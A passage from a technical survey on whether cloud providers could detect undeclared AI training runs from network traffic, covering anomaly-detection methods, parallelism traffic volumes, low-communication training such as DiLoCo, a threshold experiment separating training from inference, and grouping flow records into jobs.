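2. **Find the common patterns.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted combination of links that varies most over the week, which is the vector v of length 1 that maximises ‖Yv‖. It then finds the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.
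3. **Separate normal from anomalous patterns.** The operator goes through these components in order. The first whose values over the week include one more than three standard deviations from the mean counts as anomalous, as do all later ones.
4. **Test each interval.** Let the columns of P be the normal components. The part of a reading y that the normal patterns can reproduce is PPᵀy, and the residual is ỹ = y − PPᵀy. An alarm goes off if ‖ỹ‖² exceeds a threshold.
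5. **Name the flow.** For each flow, the method calculates how much of the residual would disappear if that flow had carried extra traffic, or too little, along its route. It picks the flow that leaves the smallest residual and estimates the number of bytes involved.

For example, the traffic on two links might normally rise and fall by the same amount. If both are 10 units above average, the reading fits the normal pattern and the residual is zero. If one is 10 above and the other only 4, the nearest normal reading is 7 above on both. The residual is then 3 and −3, which gives ‖ỹ‖² = 18. The second case is the suspicious one, even though it has less extra traffic.

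Lakhina and colleagues tested the method on two weeks of data from Sprint's European backbone, which had 49 links, and one week from Abilene, a US research network with 41. Four components were enough to describe normal traffic in each dataset. To get a list of true anomalies, they searched the flow records, which the subspace method did not use, for sudden departures from each flow's usual pattern.

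| Data | Large anomalies detected | False alarms | Right flow named | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint, first week | 9 of 9 | 1 in 999 intervals | 9 of 9 | 15.6% |
| Sprint, second week | 7 of 11 | 0 in 997 | 6 of 7 | 21.0% |
| Abilene | 5 of 6 | 10 in 1,002 | 3 of 5 | 33.0% |

The method was also tested on artificial spikes added to every flow at every point in a day. It detected 93% of the large spikes on Sprint's network and 90% on Abilene. It did worse on flows that already varied a lot, partly because the components that model normal traffic mostly describe those flows.

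The subspace method looks for one unusual flow at a time. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2005), in *Network Anomography*, allow for several. They also explain why it is better not to estimate the traffic matrix first and then search it for anomalies: the errors in the estimate can hide the anomalies. They first filter the link counts to remove whatever is predictable and only then work out which flows caused the rest. The simplest filter subtracts the previous reading. If bₜ holds the link counts and xₜ the flows in interval t, and the routes have not changed, then

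bₜ − bₜ₋₁ = A(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

The equation has the same form as before, but the unknowns are now changes in the flows, and very few of these are large. A week of data from a large US carrier contained more than six million changes in about 6,000 flows. Only one was larger than 1% of the network's average total traffic, and 18 were larger than 0.5%. An assumption of sparsity therefore fits the changes much better than it fits a backbone's traffic itself. Writing b̃ for the filtered counts and x̃ for the unknown changes, Zhang and colleagues minimise

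λ Σₖ |x̃ₖ| + Σᵢ |b̃ᵢ − (Ax̃)ᵢ|

The first sum favours solutions with few changes, and the second penalises any mismatch with the counts. The experiments used λ = 0.001, and values a hundred times larger or smaller also worked well. About 80% of the largest changes the method inferred were among the largest true ones. A least-squares solution did worse because it divided each anomaly among all the flows that could have caused it. Estimating the traffic matrix first did about as well while routes stayed fixed, but its results got much worse when up to three links failed at a time.

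In the same study, the subspace method often disagreed with other methods. The researchers compared the 30 largest anomalies it inferred with the 50 largest that each of six other methods found in the flow records. Between 16 and 23 of the 30 were missing from each list of 50. When the researchers applied those six methods to link counts, at most eight of each method's top 30 were missing. Some of the disagreement arises because the methods define anomalies differently. If traffic jumps and stays high for two hours, the subspace method may mark every interval, while a method that compares each reading with a forecast tends to mark only the beginning and the end.

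*Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, 2007) found more serious problems in a week of data from Abilene and the European research network Geant. Small changes in the number of normal components could alter the rate of false alarms by a factor of three or more. The results also depended on how the operator grouped the traffic. Coarse groups hid all but the most blatant anomalies, and fine ones made the method too sensitive to small flows. One drastic event on Geant went largely undetected because it was big enough to influence the normal components, so the method treated it as normal traffic. Even when an alarm was right, its source was hard to find, and the usual rule traced a large share of alarms to a handful of locations.

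One way to keep anomalies out of the normal pattern is to estimate both at once, as Mardani and Giannakis do. Let B be the table of link counts, now with one column per interval, and write

B ≈ A(X + Z)

where X is the normal traffic of each flow over time and Z the anomalies. X should have low rank, meaning that a few patterns over time, in different proportions, make up all the flows. Z should be sparse, with nearly all its entries zero. The method looks for the X and Z that minimise

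½‖B − A(X + Z)‖² + λ₁‖X‖₊ + λ₂ Σ|Zₖₜ|

Here ‖X‖₊ is the nuclear norm, the sum of X's singular values, which is small when a few patterns are enough to describe X. A sudden spike in one flow adds a smaller penalty in Z than in X, so it distorts the normal pattern less. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ still need to be chosen, and the separation depends on anomalies being brief and few.

### Finding the faulty machine in a training job

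Faults are harder to locate in AI training because the machines in a job wait for one another whenever they exchange data. One slow or stuck machine holds up all the others, and a healthy machine may be the first to report an error. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) cites a report that engineers took more than half an hour on average, and sometimes days, to find a faulty machine by hand.

SCOUT locates a fault by comparing accelerators that should be doing the same thing. Large jobs usually run several copies of the model on different data and divide each copy among several accelerators. Accelerators that hold the same part of different copies do equivalent work. In a job with eight accelerators and four copies, each split across two accelerators, accelerators 0, 2, 4 and 6 form one group and 1, 3, 5 and 7 form the other. If more than half of a group match, SCOUT treats the rest as possibly faulty.

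What it compares depends on the fault. When a job hangs, SCOUT checks how far each accelerator has got and which exchange it is waiting for. To find silent calculation errors, it has the group repeat the same calculation and compares short numerical fingerprints of the results. For slow accelerators, it times repeated work and flags accelerator i if

|τᵢ − m| > κd

where τᵢ is its time, m is the group's median, d measures the usual spread, and κ sets how large a deviation has to be.

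In a group of two, comparison can reveal a fault but not which member has it. Identifying the faulty member requires at least three members, most of them healthy, and comparison cannot detect a fault that affects all members equally. Meta's Llama 3 405B trained on 16,384 accelerators in groups of 128, but one earlier run on 3,072 accelerators had groups of only six. Slow communication is harder to trace than slow calculation because every accelerator in an exchange waits for the slowest. The timings therefore identify only a set of accelerators, and SCOUT has to compare several overlapping sets to find the slow machine.

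All this evidence is collected inside the job by additions to the training software. A provider with only endpoint traffic would have neither the fingerprints nor the timings, and would not know in advance which accelerators belong together. SCOUT also relies on faults being rare. Wang cites a job on 9,600 accelerators in which usually only one or two machines were faulty.

### What carries over to finding training runs

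The methods above are designed to locate rare, independent faults, mostly inside the network. A training run consists of many endpoints working normally and in step with one another. If every machine in an undeclared run is healthy, every test path works and no connection resends packets, so neither Boolean tomography nor 007 detects anything.

Methods based on traffic volume could detect a training run, but mainly when it starts or stops. Suppose all flows in a job follow the same pattern over time, given by the vector q, and the vector p gives the size of each flow. The job then adds the rank-one matrix pqᵀ to the traffic table. If the job runs for weeks on hundreds of machines, it creates a strong, lasting pattern of the kind that PCA and low-rank models assign to normal traffic. A filter that subtracts the previous reading from each new one would show a jump on the first day and a drop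 on the last.

If machine i starts sending to machine j and nothing else changes, i's sent total and j's received total go up by the same amount, so byte counts are enough to identify the new flow. But if all the machines in a job start at once and send nearly equal amounts, the counts show which machines started together, but not which of them communicate with each other. This is the same problem as with the four identical machines, and assuming sparsity does not solve it.

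The idea behind k-identifiability applies directly to groupings of machines in place of sets of failed nodes. A provider can tell two groupings apart only if at least one of its measurements would differ between them. It can't distinguish two pairs of machines from a ring of four using only one interval's totals, but it can with complete flow records. 007's tally is also a useful model because it builds a reliable ranking from many pieces of evidence that would each be unconvincing alone.

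SCOUT compares the members of a known group to find the one that behaves differently, but a provider would have to start with unlabelled machines and look for those that behave alike. This could work only if traffic from machines in the same job is similar enough to link them and different enough from their neighbours' traffic to tell them apart.

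## The traffic that AI training and inference produce

Machines in the same training job behave alike because the training software gives them similar work. How the software divides that work determines what data the machines exchange, how often, and whether it reaches a network port. The argument's first premise, that large training runs produce distinctive traffic, depends on these details.

### Four ways to divide the work

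In each training step, a batch of data moves forward through the model's layers, and each layer passes its results, called activations, to the next. A backward pass then calculates the gradient, which has one value for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training a large model takes far more memory than one accelerator has and would take far too long on one, so developers split the work across many accelerators, combining up to four methods.

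| Method | What each accelerator holds | What it sends | How often | Where the data usually travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model, but only part of the batch | Its gradient | Once per step | Between machines |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Activations to the next stage, and their gradients back to the previous one | Once each way for every portion of the batch | Between machines |
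| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, which the group adds up | About four times per layer for every portion of the batch | Inside a machine |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts" | Activations for experts held elsewhere, and the results back | Before and after every expert layer, in both passes | Inside a machine or between machines |

A mixture-of-experts model has alternative blocks within a layer, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. When developers combine parallelism methods, each copy of the model in data parallelism spans a group of accelerators.

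*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much data the accelerators exchange when eight of them train a small language model with 128 million parameters. Data parallelism requires one exchange of 256 MB per step. Pipeline parallelism sends about 50 MB forward and 50 MB back across each boundary between stages, for each portion of the batch. Tensor parallelism also exchanges 50 MB at a time, but every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds during the backward pass. Ordinary network links are too slow for that, so engineers normally keep tensor parallelism on the private links inside a machine.

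As a result, most of the data that accelerators exchange never reaches an endpoint. Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi (2026), in *MonkeyTree*, list the traffic of one training step on 128 accelerators for two models, whose names give their parameters in billions:

| Model | Tensor (inside machines) | Data (on the network) | Pipeline (on the network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 35.8 TB | 840 GB | 48 GB |
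| GPT-3 175B | 68.8 TB | 2.1 TB | 72 GB |

Only about 2% of the bytes enter the network in one case and 3% in the other. Measurements on a working cluster show the same imbalance. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese system of 100 machines, each with eight H100s and one network port per accelerator. At the busiest moment of a job on 64 machines, a port carried 22.6 GB/s, counting both directions, while each accelerator exchanged an average of 502 GB/s with its neighbours inside the machine. For a job on 32 machines, the figures were 18.9 and 114.5 GB/s. The traffic that reaches the ports is small by comparison, but it is still very large for a computer network.

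The mix of data-parallel and pipeline-parallel traffic varies from job to job. In Zabreyko and colleagues' table, data parallelism sends 17 to 29 times as many bytes as pipeline parallelism. But when Konishi and colleagues profiled one accelerator in a 32-machine run training GPT-3 175B, pipeline exchanges took 91% of its communication time and data-parallel exchanges under 4%. They had split the model into 16 stages, compared with four in Zabreyko and colleagues' case, and they measured time, which includes waiting for a neighbouring stage to finish, rather than bytes. A classifier that recognises only one mix could therefore miss a run whose developer had split the model differently.

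### How much data parallelism sends

At the end of a training step, each copy of the model has a different gradient because it has seen different data. Every copy needs the sum or average of these gradients, and the operation that computes it and delivers it to all of them is called an all-reduce. If each of N copies sent its gradient, of size G, to all the others, each would send (N−1)G, which is impractical for large N.

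A ring all-reduce is much cheaper. The members form a ring, and each divides its gradient into N chunks of size G/N.

1. In the first round, each member sends one chunk to its right-hand neighbour, which adds its own values for that chunk.
2. In each later round, each member passes on the partial sum it has just received and extended. After N−1 rounds, every member holds one chunk that contains the complete sum.
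3. The members then pass the finished chunks around the ring in the same way. After another N−1 rounds, everyone has all of them.

Each member has sent one chunk in each of 2(N−1) rounds, so the amount it sends per step is

2(N−1) × G/N = 2(N−1)/N × G

With four members and an 8 GB gradient, each chunk is 2 GB and each member sends 12 GB, compared with 24 GB by the simple method.

The formula reproduces the data-parallel figures in the table above. Those runs used four copies of the model and two bytes per value, so Llama 3 70B has a gradient of 140 GB. Each copy sends 1.5 times that, or 210 GB, so the four copies send 840 GB in total. The same calculation gives 2.1 TB for GPT-3. Many developers use a variant called fully sharded data parallelism, in which the members also divide up the stored parameters and fetch them when needed. Zabreyko and colleagues treat its traffic as having the same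 volume and pattern.

The factor 2(N−1)/N is 1 for two members, 1.5 for four, 1.75 for eight and 1.98 for 128. Because it quickly approaches 2, a provider can infer a lot about the size of the model from the amount a machine sends, but almost nothing about how many machines are training it. The ambiguity of the four identical machines can therefore arise in real training. Every machine sends and receives 1 GB per step whether two pairs each train a model with 1 GB of gradients or all four train a single model with 0.67 GB of gradients.

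### Training against answering questions

Inference, which is running a trained model to answer users' questions, needs no gradients, and the copies of the model don't need to communicate with one another. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference between training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model.

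For training, they assume two bytes per value and a step of 10 seconds. The gradient is then

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB

With many copies, the ring all-reduce makes each copy send about twice that amount per step:

2 × 1.34 TB / 10 s ≈ 268 GB/s

For inference, they take a machine with 72 accelerators, each processing 10,000 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, and two bytes are enough for one after compression. The text going in and out therefore amounts to

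72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

Training sends about 186,000 times as much. The ratio would still be above 18,000 if each step took 100 seconds, and the assumed inference rate of 10,000 tokens per second is already towards the upper end of what current hardware achieves with this model. The training figure is also physically plausible. If one copy of the model occupies 72 accelerators in training too, each has to send 3.7 GB/s, about 7% of what a 400-gigabit port can carry.

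But the estimate compares the traffic between complete copies of a model, which can differ from the traffic at a machine's ports. The inference figure counts only questions and answers because the whole model fits inside one 72-accelerator machine. A model of this size may need several ordinary eight-accelerator machines, and its activations then cross the network during inference as well as training. Some services also read the question and write the answer on different machines, and *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes how each request's stored intermediate results must then cross the network. The gap of five orders of magnitude therefore applies to measurements at a boundary that encloses one or more whole copies, and it may be smaller at the ports of individual machines.

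### How regular training traffic is

The rhythm of traffic, like its volume, is a possible sign of training. Training repeats the same calculation thousands of times, so its traffic should repeat too. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable in total but random in detail. In a profiled step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the detail was also predictable, although demand between pods surged suddenly.

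Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, tested how predictable this traffic is. They trained a model with 39 billion parameters on 64 accelerators in two configurations and mapped which accelerators exchanged data. Each map followed from the configuration, and the amounts of data from the model's dimensions, so they could calculate both without running the job. For models with 1.5 to 145 billion parameters, their formulas predicted computing and communication times with about 95% accuracy in most experiments.

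They also recorded what one accelerator sent during a step of the largest model. It alternated between sending data ("on" periods) and computing ("off" periods), and the periods kept the same lengths from one portion of the batch to the next. Avesani and colleagues explain that data moves about as fast as the link allows during an "on" period, so the average rate over a whole step is well below the peak. Pipeline parallelism adds a slower pattern on top of this one. In *HyGra*'s simulations (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), traffic rose as the first portions of the batch moved through the stages, levelled off once every stage was busy, and fell to zero as the last portions finished.

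Mixture-of-experts models produce less regular traffic, because the data determines which experts process it. Even so, Li and colleagues found structure in the traffic of a small one. In their basic scheme, each expert layer needs four exchanges per step, two in each pass. All four are either identical or mirror images, because whatever goes to an expert has to come back. The traffic became more even over the first 500 steps, as the model learned to spread work across its experts. Li and colleagues' formula was off by 8% to 10% for this model.

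The best evidence from a real job comes from *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026). To speed up simulations by skipping repeated situations, Long, Gao and colleagues counted how often the same set of flows competed for the same links. A trace of an 18-billion-parameter model training on 256 A100s contained 65,870 such situations, of which only 1,488 were distinct, so each occurred 44 times on average. Flows ran at nearly constant rates for 98.82% of the trace. In their simulations, the share was above 99% for a conventional model of GPT-3's size and about 97.5% for mixture-of-experts models. Long and colleagues warn that traffic in public clouds with many tenants repeats less. This matters for a provider because another tenant's traffic can change which flows compete even when the training job has not changed.

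All these studies start with a known job and describe its traffic, but a provider would have to infer an unknown job from traffic. A predictable pattern helps only if the provider's instruments can record it. The "on" and "off" periods last milliseconds, while Konishi and colleagues read their port counters every 60 seconds, which they note smooths out the bursts within a step. With counters this slow, a provider would see only a high rate that hardly changes for days. The study's switch counters added up all the traffic in a pod, so the totals for one job also included a smaller job running next to it.

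### Training that communicates rarely

Developers have good reasons to reduce this traffic. Li and colleagues analysed production jobs on 384 to 1,664 accelerators and found that communication took up to 55% of a step. Developers also want to train across data centres that are far apart, where fast links are expensive. The best-known method for reducing traffic is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes DiLoCo and its successors.

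DiLoCo divides the accelerators into M groups, each with its own copy of the model. Every group trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. It then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange, and the groups average these changes:

Δ = (1/M) Σₘ (θₘ,old − θₘ,new)

where θₘ,old and θₘ,new are the parameters of group m before and after the H steps. A second optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies it to the shared starting point. All groups continue from the result.

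The change Δ has as many values as a gradient, so one exchange is as large as before but happens only once in H steps. If a step takes time T, the average rate for each group is about

2(M−1)/M × G / (H × T)

For the 671-billion-parameter model with many groups and H = 500, this comes to 537 MB/s, down from 268 GB/s but still more than 370 times the inference rate of 1.4 MB/s. To reach that rate by raising H alone, the groups would have to work separately for about 186,000 steps at a time, or three weeks at 10 seconds per step.

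The peak rate stays the same when the average falls. On a link that carries 268 GB/s, the exchange would fill the link for 10 seconds and then leave it idle for 83 minutes. A provider that reads its counters every minute would see regular spikes, which could be even easier to notice than a constant flow.

Later versions remove the spikes. Streaming DiLoCo splits the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The Google team's experiments used 24 fragments and set H to 24, so one fragment was due at every step and the traffic became low and steady. The groups kept training while the data was in transit. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets the groups run at different speeds. Each group sends its fragments to a central synchroniser, which runs on machines without accelerators, merges whatever has arrived and sends the result back. Because the groups are no longer synchronised with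 one another and normally exchange no data directly, matching timing and direct traffic become weaker signs that they belong to the same run.

Developers can also make each exchange smaller or less regular. Using four bits per value instead of 16 cuts the volume to a quarter. In the Google team's tests, this barely affected a 2-billion-parameter model, but using two bits raised its error measure by 32%. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) explains that SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes and saves the rest to add to the next exchange. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval between exchanges as training proceeds, so the spikes no longer come at a fixed interval. In pre-training, this reduced the frequency of exchanges by 27% relative to DiLoCo.

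These savings cost little in quality at the sizes tested. After training on a trillion tokens, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and eight groups, against 70.1 with ordinary data parallelism. Results were also close at 9 billion parameters. The Google team calculated the bandwidth that two data centres would need to train the 5-billion-parameter model if each step took one second and the accelerators were to spend 90% of their time computing:

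| Method | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 104 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.7 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with four-bit values | 0.43 Gbit/s |

The lowest figure, about 54 MB/s, is a 240-fold reduction, but it would still stand out next to a service that only sends and receives text.

### An experiment on four accelerators

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published an experiment that tested whether a limit on traffic between machines could separate permitted inference from forbidden training. They compared ordinary training, inference and DiLoCo on the same two machines, which they rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each machine had two A100s, and a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected them. A small program on each machine read the network counters every 15 seconds, and they mostly worked with five-minute averages.

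The training runs fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps and then a small mixture-of-experts model, using fully sharded data parallelism across all four accelerators. The inference runs used a 70-billion-parameter language model, an image generator and a video generator.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Training, both models | 2–3 GB/s, almost constant |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s on average, with brief spikes |
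| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Less than images, with longer pauses between bursts |
| DiLoCo training | Nothing most of the time, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |

Training sent at least 200,000 times as much data as text inference, close to the ratio calculated for the much larger model. After looking at the results, the researchers proposed one alarm for rates above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB sent in an hour. Both training runs were far above these thresholds, and all three kinds of inference stayed below 1 MB/s once the model was in memory. Loading a model onto the accelerators exceeded 1 MB/s, so a real system would need an exception for loading, which the researchers point out moves data in only one direction.

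The DiLoCo test repeated the Llama 3.1 8B training with an exchange every 500 steps. This cut the total data from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, a factor of roughly 100 rather than the 500 that the simple formula gives, and the alarms still caught the run easily. At 2 GB/s, the original 10 TB would have taken about 83 minutes to send. Spread over the same time, 100 GB averages 20 MB/s, which is 20 times the proposed threshold and 2,000 times the rate of text inference.

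The experiment did separate training from inference, but its setup made this easier. The language model used for inference fitted on one machine, so little besides questions and answers needed to cross the link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also chose the thresholds by looking at graphs of these same runs, so the experiment cannot give a false alarm rate for new workloads. Image generation already came close to setting off the alarm. It reached 700 kB/s at one request every two seconds, or about 1.4 MB per image, so a service that produced one image per second would set it off. They therefore recommend adjusting the threshold to the service. They did not test scientific computing, such as weather simulation, and they expect the separation to hold mainly for pre-training that updates all of a model's parameters, not for reinforcement learning or for fine-tuning that changes only a few of them.

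Their DiLoCo run was also basic. The changes to an 8-billion-parameter model take up 4 GB in four-bit values, and with two machines, each has to send that amount once per exchange. A streaming version that spread each exchange over two hours would send 2 GB an hour, or about 0.56 MB/s, and exceed neither threshold. Nobody has tested whether the model would still learn well on this setup, which depends on how many steps fit into two hours.

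In another respect, the small scale made detection harder. Each machine could hold the whole 8-billion-parameter model, so ordinary DiLoCo steps put no traffic on the network, and only the exchanges every 500 steps were visible. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters would require many machines in each DiLoCo group, and those machines would exchange gradients or activations at every step. A provider that measures every port would then see heavy traffic within each group and very little between groups. This would be good evidence of training, but the provider could easily mistake one large run for several smaller ones.

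## Grouping machines into jobs when every flow is recorded

With complete flow records, every measurement in y = Ax is a single flow, so there is no inverse problem to solve. The remaining task is to decide which entries of the traffic matrix belong to the same job.

The simplest rule treats the log as a graph, with a dot for every network port and a line between any two ports that exchanged data. A connected component is a set of dots linked to one another, directly or through other members, and to nothing outside the set. To find the components, a program puts each port in its own group and goes through the log once, merging the sender's and receiver's groups at every record. Each group left at the end is a candidate job.

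Training traffic suits this rule. Meta (2024) reports that AI workloads on its training networks produce far fewer and less varied flows than ordinary data centre workloads, and that a single flow can fill a port. Such large flows are hard to miss even if the switch logs only a sample of packets. A 1 GB transfer takes about 244,000 packets of 4,096 bytes, so a switch that logged one packet in 10,000 would still record about 24 of them.

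### From flow records to a training timeline

A cloud provider already groups machines this way. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a system that Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong developed to diagnose slow training jobs. It has run on a large production platform since October 2024. The provider cannot look inside its tenants' software, so LLMPrism works from flow records alone, in five steps:

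1. **Merge accelerators that exchange flows.** This is the connected-components rule, applied to accelerators.
2. **Merge groups that occupy the same set of servers.** Traffic on the private links inside a machine never reaches a switch, so one job can first appear as several unconnected groups.
3. **Split the flows into training steps.** A change-point detector, an algorithm that flags the moment when the statistics of a series shift, finds the boundaries.
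4. **Label each pair of accelerators.** The sizes of the flows indicate whether the pair exchanges pipeline or data-parallel traffic.
5. **Rebuild the timeline.** The labelled flows show when each accelerator was communicating and when each step ended.

Six invented flows are enough to try the first two steps. Five machines, A to E, each have two accelerators, and every accelerator has its own port.

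| Flow | From | To | Group after step 1 | Servers the group occupies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B1 | First | A, B |
| 2 | A2 | B2 | Second | A, B |
| 3 | C1 | D1 | Third | C, D, E |
| 4 | D1 | E1 | Third | C, D, E |
| 5 | C2 | D2 | Fourth | C, D, E |
| 6 | D2 | E2 | Fourth | C, D, E |

Step 1 gives four groups. The first two occupy the same servers, as do the last two, so step 2 leaves two jobs, one with four accelerators and one with six. Without step 2, a provider would count twice as many jobs as there are and underestimate the size of each. On machines with eight accelerators, the error could be a factor of eight.

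Step 2 can also go wrong. If a customer ran one job on A1 and B1 and another on A2 and B2, the rule would merge them, because both occupy machines A and B. If the log had missed flow 6, the fourth group would appear to occupy only C and D, so its servers would no longer match the third group's and an exact comparison would report three jobs. Merging any groups that share a machine would fix this, but it could also chain together separate jobs that each had a few accelerators on the same machine.

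Some clusters don't need step 2. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s, in which the eight accelerators in each machine share a single network card. Flow records there identify machines, not accelerators, so they cannot split a job's accelerators in one machine into separate groups. However, two jobs on the same machine would look like one.

Step 3 looks for pauses between transfers. If transfers between two accelerators begin at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds and then at 10, 11, 12 and 13, the gap between start times jumps from one second to seven, and the detector places a boundary there. Step 4 uses transfer sizes to distinguish pipeline traffic from data-parallel traffic. Pipeline neighbours pass on activations of the same size for every portion of the batch, while a data-parallel exchange sends pieces of several sizes. A refinement then checks the labels against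 one another. If accelerators 1 and 2 hold copies of the same part of the model, and so do 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 do too, and traffic between them should carry the same label.

However, the flow sizes in a switch's log depend partly on software settings. To spread its training traffic over more routes, Meta tried splitting each message across several connections and, separately, sending whole messages over different connections in turn. Splitting messages makes the recorded flows smaller even though the training is the same, so a provider would have to add the pieces together before comparing sizes.

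Step 5 works because the data-parallel exchange comes at the end of a training step. The last flow of each exchange marks the end of a step, so the time between consecutive marks is the length of a step. This lets the provider measure how fast a tenant's job is running without installing anything on the tenant's machines.

### How well it worked

LLMPrism used one minute of flows to find 19 jobs among 2,880 accelerators. Jiang and colleagues tested the parallelism labels on five jobs with 1,024 accelerators each, and the refinement raised the share of correct labels from 96% to 100%. The reconstructed timelines were accurate to within 0.3%, or 30 milliseconds in a 10-second step.

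This is strong evidence for the argument's third premise, that an observer can assign traffic to a group of machines, if the observer has flow records and the jobs are ordinary training jobs. It is weaker evidence about error rates. Even if all 19 groups were right, a method that gets 15% of jobs wrong would do that well about one time in twenty. Heim and colleagues fear that a 5% error rate may already be too high for reporting customers to a regulator, and ruling out that rate would take 59 jobs in a row without a mistake.

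The test also left out much of what a verifier would face. The platform hosted training, so LLMPrism never had to distinguish training from other workloads. The correct answers came from tenants inside the company, who could say what they were running. They had no reason to hide their jobs and stood to gain from a system that diagnosed slow ones.

### Finding a group does not reveal its purpose

A connected component is evidence that machines work together, but it doesn't show what they are working on. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems at ByteDance that would be hard to tell apart by their connections. Both store a recommendation model's parameters on many servers. In the inference system, machines called rankers fetch the parameters they need to answer a user's request. In the training system, trainers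 also fetch parameters, then send updates back to the servers.

| System | Parameter servers | Workers | Machines in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 300 | 124 rankers | 424 |
| Training | 124 | 346 trainers | 470 |

The grouping rule would return two jobs of similar size, each with workers on one side and servers on the other. Rankers send requests and receive parameters, while trainers also send updates. Flow records include direction and size, so a provider could try to identify the training job by looking for heavy traffic from workers to servers. Huang and colleagues were studying how to speed up both systems and did not test this method. The US export rule of November 2026 exempts commercial recommender systems, so a provider would also need to know what kind of model the 470 machines were training.

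Language models raise the same problem when one copy is too large for a single machine. Meta (2026) says its inference clusters need fast communication between the parts of a model that run on different machines. Those machines would form a connected component too.

In *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns*, Whalen, Engle and colleagues (2012) tried to identify supercomputer programs from their communication graphs. They used 328 logs of scientific programs and benchmarks from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and compared pairs of runs to determine whether the same program had produced both.

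| What the method compares | Runs of the same program matched | Runs of different programs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graphs, which must correspond exactly | 26.6% | 0% |
| Frequent patterns among four processors, ignoring the type of message | 77.6% | 2.2% |
| The mix of message types that each processor sends | 92.3% | 0.5% |

Exact comparison failed because the same program can produce different graphs. For instance, a molecular simulator's communication changed with the arrangement of the molecules. The best method used a logging tool inside the program to record commands from its communication library, such as "send to one processor" or "send to all". A switch does not log these commands, so the second row is closer to what a cloud provider could do with flow records. That method took days to run, and Whalen and colleagues had to leave out some of the larger graphs, including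 ones with 512 or more processors. Their task was harder than a regulator's, though, because a regulator only needs to recognise training, not identify the program.

The purpose was partly similar. *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2013) presents a machine-learning version as a first step against the misuse of computing systems, when criminals were selling access to cloud machines on the black market.

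A scientific simulation can be grouped correctly but misclassified as training. In the 2012 data, each of an atmospheric simulator's 64 processors exchanged data mainly with its immediate neighbours. The grouping rule would return one job. But if the neighbours exchanged blocks of the same size at every time step, a rule like LLMPrism's would probably label the traffic as pipeline parallelism, because it has no label for "not training". Grouping could fail for Monte Carlo programs, which repeat a calculation many times with random inputs. Their processors barely communicate, so a large computation could appear in the log as hundreds of separate machines.

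Recent work on recognising AI training mostly uses signals other than network traffic. Scher and Thiergart treated differences between training and inference in high-level chip measurements as speculative. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, have since measured one in the electric current of a GPU. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The model update at the end of a training step was especially recognisable. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses chip readings for the same three-way classification, on 152 workloads. A provider could group machines by their flows and then classify each group by its current or chip readings, but this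 would require more than endpoint traffic.

### When unrelated jobs share a server

A weakness of connected components is that one stray line merges two groups. If machines B and E in the six-flow example read their training data from the same storage server, the two jobs form a single component of five machines and the server. A shared internet gateway or error-log server would have the same effect.

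In DeepSeek's cluster, about 1,250 machines with accelerators share nearly 200 storage servers, and storage traffic travels on the same network as gradient traffic. If every job reads from enough of those servers, the simple rule would merge the whole cluster into one job with 10,000 accelerators. A regulator would then see one very large undeclared run, even if the cluster were running a hundred small projects.

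Meta's design avoids most of this. Each training rack connects to two separate networks. The frontend is used for loading data, saving copies of the model and logging, while the backend connects only the accelerators' network cards, so its flow records contain no storage traffic. Where there is only one network, the provider knows what hardware it owns and can remove machines without accelerators from the graph before grouping.

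Deleting them is dangerous because such machines connect the parts of some training runs, as the central synchroniser does in Decoupled DiLoCo. If the provider deleted the synchroniser, a run with eight groups would look like eight smaller jobs, each of which might fall below a reporting threshold. Similarly, if the provider mistook ByteDance's parameter servers for storage and deleted them, the training job would look like 346 trainers with no recorded connection to each other.

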